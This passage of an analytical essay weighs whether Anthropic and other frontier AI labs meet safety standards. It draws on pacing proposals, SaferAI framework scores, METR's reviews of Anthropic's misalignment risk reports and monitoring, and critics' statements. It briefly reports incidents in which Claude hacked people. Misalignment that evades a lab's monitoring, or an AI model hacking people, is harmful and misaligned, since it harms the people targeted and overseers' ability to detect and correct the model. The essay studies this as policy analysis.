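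In the example, Karnofsky was adding outcomes between 4% and 13%, and perhaps some above 13%. This is a reasonable way to lengthen the list of alternatives, and Gaus's doubts about distant ideals support it, because nobody has seen how a partial pause would work. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and so had a financial interest in the company, which he disclosed at the start of the post. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

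He settled on responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views of the danger could support. A commenter replied that governments wanted to show they were doing something about AI, and that a weak measure might satisfy them when a stronger one was achievable.

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe attacked this sort of compromise in a post written soon after such policies appeared. They had met many people who thought it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI but considered this infeasible. These people advocated something milder, and kept quiet about what they really wanted so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe told them "YOU ARE the Overton window" in response to their worries about that window, the range of policies that the public regards as respectable.

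The argument is that an estimate of what is feasible can make itself true. Suppose 100 experts privately want a pause, but each will say so only after 20 others have. Nobody speaks, and a politician who counts public statements finds no support for a pause. If 20 experts spoke without waiting, the other 80 would follow. The experts create this soft constraint by staying silent, although each sees it as a fact about everyone else.

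Leahy and Gabe also called this silence lying, which is a weaker part of their case. One commenter answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not deny wanting $20. Karnofsky had publicly said he would prefer a pause, though he acknowledged that people might think he opposed one because he did not campaign for it. Another commenter suggested that many people in the field might say nothing about stopping because they do not think AI progress should stop. If so, a call for honesty would reveal less support for stopping than Leahy and Gabe expected.

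### A duty to change the circumstances

Labs have more influence over what is feasible than commentators do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) argues that they therefore have a greater duty to use that influence. He writes that AI company leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know whether that would justify building the technology, only that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building it must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*."

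His argument is hard to dismiss as nirvana thinking, because he accepts the labs' description of the world and asks only that they treat the situation they describe as something they can affect. A lab that justifies its conduct by pointing to a bad situation has more reason than anyone else to want that situation to end.

However, "everything in their power" is a demanding standard. Taken literally, it could require a lab to spend all its money on a campaign with almost no chance of success. In the example, a lab that did nothing but press for a slowdown, with a 5% chance of success, would raise the risk. A more plausible version would require a lab to do whatever makes a better outcome most likely, which could include staying in business.

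Even this version would require candour, since politicians are unlikely to act on a danger that the companies play down. Soares complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to the resignation of Jacob Coxon. The content of a lab's lobbying matters as well. Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A lab that proposed only such bills would not necessarily be pressing for an improvement.

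As part of Anthropic's answer, Amodei writes in his September essay that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second possibility corresponds to the careless rival in the example. The example leaves out the first because it counts only catastrophes. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If someone considered the delay to medicine as bad as four extra percentage points of catastrophic risk, a successful slowdown would score 8 instead of 4, and the lab would need a 20% chance of success, not 11%, to prefer pressing for a slowdown over continuing.

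According to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic says that a pause by one lab would hand the lead to a rival and would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good reply to someone who wants Anthropic to pause and do nothing else, but it does not answer Soares, who wants the company to help create that deliberation. Amodei's two essays on pacing partly respond to Soares by proposing laws that would bind every frontier developer. Amodei opposes a general pause partly on grounds of feasibility, but he also thinks it is undesirable, and that objection would remain even if a pause became more feasible.

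### What bears on the odds

The labs' own statements changed quickly in 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took Amodei to be saying that others would go ahead regardless and to be ruling out doing much about it. By September, Amodei was writing that developers had to slow down. The September essay treats the speed of the race as a matter of choice, though this does not strictly contradict the January essay, because something inevitable can still arrive later.

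OpenAI moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). A few days later he publicly supported pacing and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Anyone who assumed in January that these companies would remain unwilling to slow down would have been wrong, at least about what they would say.

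Statements are easy to make, so conduct is better evidence. Zarkesh gives particular weight to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast a company is improving. OpenAI published them with no assurance that its competitors would do the same, and Zarkesh calls this an olive branch. Labs could use such figures to agree on a limit to how fast models improve, but Zarkesh also suspects that OpenAI may expect such a limit to favor it over its rivals.

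Labs can be willing to slow down without agreeing on how to do it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has taken employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and stresses how difficult it will be to get all the frontier developers to agree. Zarkesh explains part of the difficulty. Perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, since later training and safeguards also matter. Shared tests of what models can do and how safely they behave might track the danger better but could be too hard to carry out. Any method will favour some labs over others, and even with outside inspectors, each lab would have to trust its rivals to respect the spirit of the agreement.

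Karpf doubts that the companies should set the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he denies that any particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when it asked for a slowdown. On this view, the chance of success depends more on whether governments act than on goodwill between chief executives.

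What the labs are discussing also differs from the slowdown in the example. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people, but wrote in the same announcement that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. A mild agreement that reduced the risk only from 12% to 11% might be quite likely, while the agreement that would reduce it to 4% remained unlikely. Evidence that labs will accept a mild agreement is therefore weak evidence that they will accept the stronger one.

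The labs are also poorly placed to estimate the odds. Zarkesh argues that a company that justifies its speed by its distrust of its rivals has an incentive to stay pessimistic about them, because its speed becomes harder to defend as their intentions look better. Employees who think of themselves as altruists have a similar personal incentive, and Zarkesh recognised its full extent only after leaving. In the example, pessimism about rivals raises the 15% and lowers *p*, and both changes make continuing look better. A lab's estimate that a slowdown has a one in twenty chance is therefore less reliable than the same estimate from someone who would gain nothing by it.

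## Passing or failing a lab against a minimum standard

Suppose a health inspector tests every well in a village and finds more arsenic in each one than the law allows. The inspector can fail them all without knowing what perfect water is like, and can still identify the cleanest well. A minimum standard for AI labs works the same way, and every lab may fall short of it, including the best one.

If the top-ranked lab falls below a minimum standard, we can infer that every other lab does too only if the ranking and the standard use the same measure. If the well with the least arsenic has too much, all the others do too, but the well with the clearest water might contain the most arsenic. Likewise, if Anthropic takes more care than any other lab and still takes too little, every lab takes too little. But if it fails because its models are too powerful for anyone to control, a careless lab with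 weaker models might pass.

If the cleanest well fails the test but the villagers have nothing else to drink, they may have to keep using it while they dig a new one. Likewise, Anthropic could be unsafe even if closing it would make things worse.

### Where the pass mark comes from

The most direct way to set a pass mark is to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the same attitude to risk can lead to very different limits, depending on whether the regulator looks at each person's risk or at the average number of deaths. Suppose a regulator lets a chemical plant operate if it has no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill the 100 people living nearby. If the regulator applied this limit to a lab whose models could kill everyone, each person would run the same risk from the lab as each neighbour does from the plant. But the plant would kill 0.01 people a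 year on average, while the lab, with about 8 billion people at risk, would kill 800,000. To bring the lab's average down to the plant's, the regulator would need a limit of about 1 in 800 billion, and nobody could show that a lab met it.

The number of labs also matters. If ten labs each just meet a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator who cares about the total would have to tighten the limit for every lab whenever a new one opened.

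An assessor who cannot settle on a number can borrow the practices of industries that already manage serious dangers, such as aviation and nuclear power. But these practices may be too lax for AI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may not work if the first serious accident is global or irreversible.

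*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar objection to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino had compared court orders blocking a dangerous model to the action courts can already take over urgent chemical or workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, where people can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent.

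The same practices may also be hard for a young industry to copy, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why AI companies score badly against them. But the industry's youth doesn't make a lab's models any less dangerous.

Legal thresholds come from bargaining. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the risk threshold in its draft bill directly from California law. Mowshowitz answered that such thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. A lab that stays within the threshold has obeyed the law, but the threshold may not be set at a safe level.

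A lab's own promises are the hardest standard for it to reject. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, uses a related standard when he compares Anthropic's conduct with its leaders' stated beliefs about the danger. But judging companies by their promises favours those that promise little. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce the chance of a fine by writing only that it "may consider" a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which made it less likely to break its word, whether or not it became any safer.

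### Sixty-five criteria without a pass mark

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, examined the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in a study published in December 2025. In these documents, which include Anthropic's RSP, the companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, weighted each one, and scored every company on all of them. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

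| Part of the framework | What it should cover | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, and ways to find unknown ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
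| Whole framework | | 18% | 54% |

To get the last column, the researchers took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scored 60% for audits and nothing for security, and another scored the reverse. With equal weights, each would average 30%, but their best practices combined would score 60%.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic. This comparison avoids Demsetz's nirvana fallacy because each practice is one that some company has already committed to. Hamlin's warning that options may be feasible separately but not together applies less here than usual. For example, a company that appoints a risk officer can still commission an internal audit. But the study scores written commitments, and carrying them all out might be much harder than writing them down.

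Stelling and colleagues assess frameworks against a list of weighted criteria. They write that assessing frameworks "requires an ideal to measure against", which seems to support Rawls against Sen, but they did not need a description of a perfect AI company to give seven of the 12 companies a score of zero for internal audit. Even a score of 100% would not show that a lab was perfect, because the study checks whether a document contains commitments, not whether the company keeps them.

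The study doesn't set a pass mark either, so a score of 34% can't be read as a fail the way it might be on a school exam. A total can also hide a dangerous weakness, because a company can make up for a low score in one area with a high score in another, as if good parking could make up for running a red light in a driving test.

A minimum standard can avoid this by setting a floor for each area. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, so a floor of 25% in that area would fail all of them. It would also fail the imaginary company that combined all their best practices. An assessor could reach this verdict without knowing what a perfect score would require, though someone would still have to defend the choice of 25%.

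The companies' low scores in this area also mean that they have mostly failed to set themselves clear pass marks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For example, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping its old promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without knowing what levels it considered acceptable.

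The 34% score dates from before Anthropic restructured its policy, so it does not apply to the current version. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some companies were weakening their commitments without clear justification. They also warned that companies measuring their risk relative to competitors could end up lowering standards together.

### A low risk and a weak argument

Frameworks describe what companies plan to do, while risk reports describe how dangerous they think their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals of their own. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that severe, widespread misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

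Whether such an argument is good enough depends on what probabilities its words stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance and "somewhat likely" means 60%. If misalignment of this kind would cause a catastrophe unless someone prevented it, the remaining risk is 40% of 1%, or 0.4%. But if the two phrases mean 5% and 55%, the remaining risk is 45% of 5%, or 2.25%. Both readings are reasonable, but with a risk limit of 1%, the company would pass only on the first.

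Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

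The reviewers were therefore testing both whether the risk was low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was low. Anthropic probably passed the first test, but it failed the second.

Readers need to see a report's working to judge how much its conclusion should reassure them. In an invented example, suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods give the result "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If the methods would also give that result 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low risk" report should make the reader only about 91% sure, so the reader learns very little from it even if they agree with its conclusion. If the methods would give that result only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same report should make the reader almost 99% sure.

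The reason for the low risk matters too. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the next model may not be safe. A lab that passed because of strong safeguards has more reason to expect its next model to pass, though more capable models can also defeat safeguards that used to work.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto gives a company a power over its examiner's report that few others being examined have.

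In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

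This makes it risky to treat a reviewer's agreement as a pass for the company. The company's conclusion was right in that case, but outsiders supplied much of the evidence for it. By November, when METR reviewed the research section of the August report, Anthropic was sharing much more private data. METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything the company had removed, so readers could at least tell how much of the argument they were not seeing.

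### Adding up the risks

METR's reviewers questioned whether Anthropic had shown that particular risks were low. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that labs do not estimate total risk. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and concentrated on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they considered the strongest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series that presents only the views of its named authors.

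They compare a lab to someone walking through a minefield, who should avoid the mines that a detector can find, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. They think most frameworks address the first task and some address the second, but almost none addresses the third.

Collman and colleagues' main example is an AI that is extremely good at persuading people. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised this danger but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues think these positions conflict, because Anthropic would have had a good reason to leave persuasion out if it had estimated that the risk was very small, but not if it simply didn't understand the risk.

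Suppose a lab has listed five dangers and reduced the risk from each to 0.1%, so the listed risks add up to about 0.5%. If the pass mark is a total risk of 1%, the lab passes only if the risk from everything it has not listed is below about 0.5%. If the unlisted risk is 2%, the lab fails, and would fail even if it removed all five listed dangers.

An estimate of unknown dangers is a guess. An engineer can measure how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves, but nobody has thousands of advanced AI systems whose failures they can count. Collman and colleagues want labs to publish an estimate anyway, as NASA often does for the chance of a catastrophic failure, and to revise it as they learn more. They expect people to attack the estimates, and think that is largely why labs should publish them.

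A lab could still choose a convenient guess, but outsiders would learn more from it than from the word "acceptable", because other experts could make their own estimates and ask the lab to explain the difference. A lab that goes ahead with a dangerous model is already acting as if the total risk were low enough, and publishing its estimate would only make that assumption visible.

Collman and colleagues think a lab should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. Unlike a fixed limit, this standard could allow almost any risk if the benefits were large enough. A lab that expected its models to cure most diseases could accept a much higher chance of catastrophe than one that expected to sell better office software. People who would share the danger but not the benefits could reasonably prefer a fixed limit. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate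 would show that the risk is unacceptable even with the benefits taken into account.

They also complained that Anthropic had never published an analysis showing that its work reduced risk overall. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a section of the August 2026 report that covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company. So the company has since addressed the subject, but to answer the complaint fully it would have to estimate both the risk it adds and the risk it removes.

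### Why the critics named Anthropic

A standard that every lab fails does not explain why anyone singles out one lab for criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement* gives a reason in its introduction, which says that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing to build superintelligence, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

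"Not a safe AI company" can therefore mean that the company is too dangerous, which the organisers presumably think is also true of its rivals, or that it does not deserve the description it gives itself. If a shop sells ordinary eggs as free-range, a customer can complain about that shop in particular even if its eggs are no worse than anyone else's.

The complaints about Anthropic's warnings and weakened pledges are of the second kind, because they compare the company's conduct with its own statements. A rival that had never issued warnings or made pledges could not fail such a test, however dangerous it was. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

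The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition". They include Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These two can hardly share a minimum standard for building AI. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, saying that the signatories disagree on almost everything but see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

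As Sen argued, people can agree on a conclusion for different reasons, and a coalition this broad makes the complaint harder to dismiss as one faction's view. But the signatories would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do next. One might want it to stop building advanced AI, while another might be satisfied if it stopped lobbying for regulation and calling itself safe. The number and variety of signatures are good evidence that many people distrust the company, but weak evidence about how dangerous its models are.

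Elmore's standard is that no one should try to build superintelligence without scientific consensus that it is safe and the public's consent. Every lab trying to build it fails this standard, and she can say so without describing a perfect lab. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she also explains why she criticises Anthropic when other companies might be worse. She thinks it does the same harm as the others, and further harm by popularising the idea that someone can build superintelligence safely.

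Elmore's test requires both low risk and the consent of the people at risk. A lab with a very low chance of causing a catastrophe would still fail if nobody had asked those people, so it could not pass just by publishing a better estimate of the risk. The public might also consent to something very dangerous, and a lab doing it would fail too.

### Two lists

In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done and asked what sort of company it really was. Mowshowitz reprinted Amodei's reply, which also included a list.

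Calvin's first four items concern the pace of development, and include $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. The next two are the changes to the RSP and a weaker framework that Anthropic wrote alongside it. The last three are a letter to Congress, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked draft bill. In the letter, Anthropic said that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, had caused incidents in which Claude hacked people. It later retreated from this claim.

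Amodei listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially and made AI safer. They included supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, blocking uses of its models that might help people make biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He argued that these choices "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

A lab's good actions can outweigh its bad ones in an overall assessment, but they cannot offset a failure to meet a minimum standard. A restaurant that gives free meals to the homeless still fails its hygiene inspection if there are rats in the kitchen. If a critic thinks Anthropic's safeguards fall below an acceptable level, the company's support for a good law cannot make up for that, except to the extent that the law improves the safeguards.

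The cost of a choice is also a poor measure of how much it improves safety, since a company can spend a great deal on a precaution that does not work. Cost is better evidence of motive, because a company that cared only about profit would avoid the expense. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and does not see the choices as cynical schemes. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, and a choice that a company had to make reveals less about its values.

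The two men disagree less about the individual items than the length of their lists suggests. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He seems to think a company should not aim for zero errors. That is sensible for remarks and draft bills, which people can correct, but it would be a much weaker defence of an error in a safeguard against a permanent catastrophe.

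Amodei described the first four items as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. Other frontier companies also buy computing power and use AI in their research, so his description answers the objection that Anthropic is worse than they are, but not the objection that the ordinary business of frontier companies is too dangerous.

The clearest contradiction concerns the RSP. Calvin faults Anthropic for dropping its commitment to stop, while Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. They cannot both be right about whether Anthropic should have made it.

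### Better than the rest and still failing

Mowshowitz himself combines a ranking with a pass mark when he judges that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still insufficient. He credits Anthropic with a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks people's opinion of the company depends on how they weight its different parts and on what they think would be sufficient.

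Jacob Coxon made a similar double judgement on resigning from Anthropic. Coxon said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026), but thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, while OpenAI's had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's better understanding is not enough for it to meet the minimum standard. It might even make the company more blameworthy, since people who understand a danger have less excuse for creating it.

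CA23 calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, but credits the company with models that show less everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's and with probably having improved its competitors' safety practices. Suppose someone with a similar view scores each lab's effect on the world from −10 to 10, and gives −8 to one company, −7 to another and −4 to Anthropic. Anthropic ranks first, but all three labs fail if the minimum standard is zero, meaning that a lab should not do more harm than good.

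If the pass mark is zero, which seems a natural choice, whether a lab passes can depend on what the scores measure. A lab that builds dangerous models might score −4 if the scores measure the harm it causes directly, but 2 if they compare the world with the lab to the world without it and a worse company would take its place. Two people who agree about everything the lab does could therefore disagree about whether it passes.

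| Judgement of Anthropic | Kind of verdict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: its costly safety choices outweigh its mistakes | An overall balance | Evidence that the choices did little for safety |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*: it is not a safe AI company | A minimum standard, based partly on the company's own words | Evidence that its conduct matches its warnings and pledges |
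| Elmore: it does the same harm as other labs, and more | A minimum standard and a ranking | Scientific consensus on safety together with public consent, or evidence that rivals do more harm |
| Mowshowitz: it may be the best available, but is insufficient | A ranking and a minimum standard | A better lab, or evidence that its methods are enough |
| Jurkovic and colleagues: the risk is probably low, but the report does not establish this | Minimum standards for risk and for evidence | Signs of dangerous abilities, or a stronger argument from the company |

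Several of these judgements are compatible, even though they seem to conflict. Jurkovic and colleagues considered models that Anthropic had in July 2026, while the statement is largely about what the company is racing to build. Its models could have posed little risk in July even if its plans were reckless. Amodei could also be right that Anthropic has made many large sacrifices for safety, even if the statement's signatories are right that the company is still not safe.

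Elmore and CA23 disagree more directly. Anthropic may have done some good that other labs have not, by making its competitors more careful, and some harm that they have not, by persuading the public that superintelligence is safe in the right hands. To say whether it is better or worse than its rivals, one would have to estimate the size of each effect. But Elmore would fail the company even if its influence on rivals were the larger effect, because scientists and the public would still not have agreed to what it is building.
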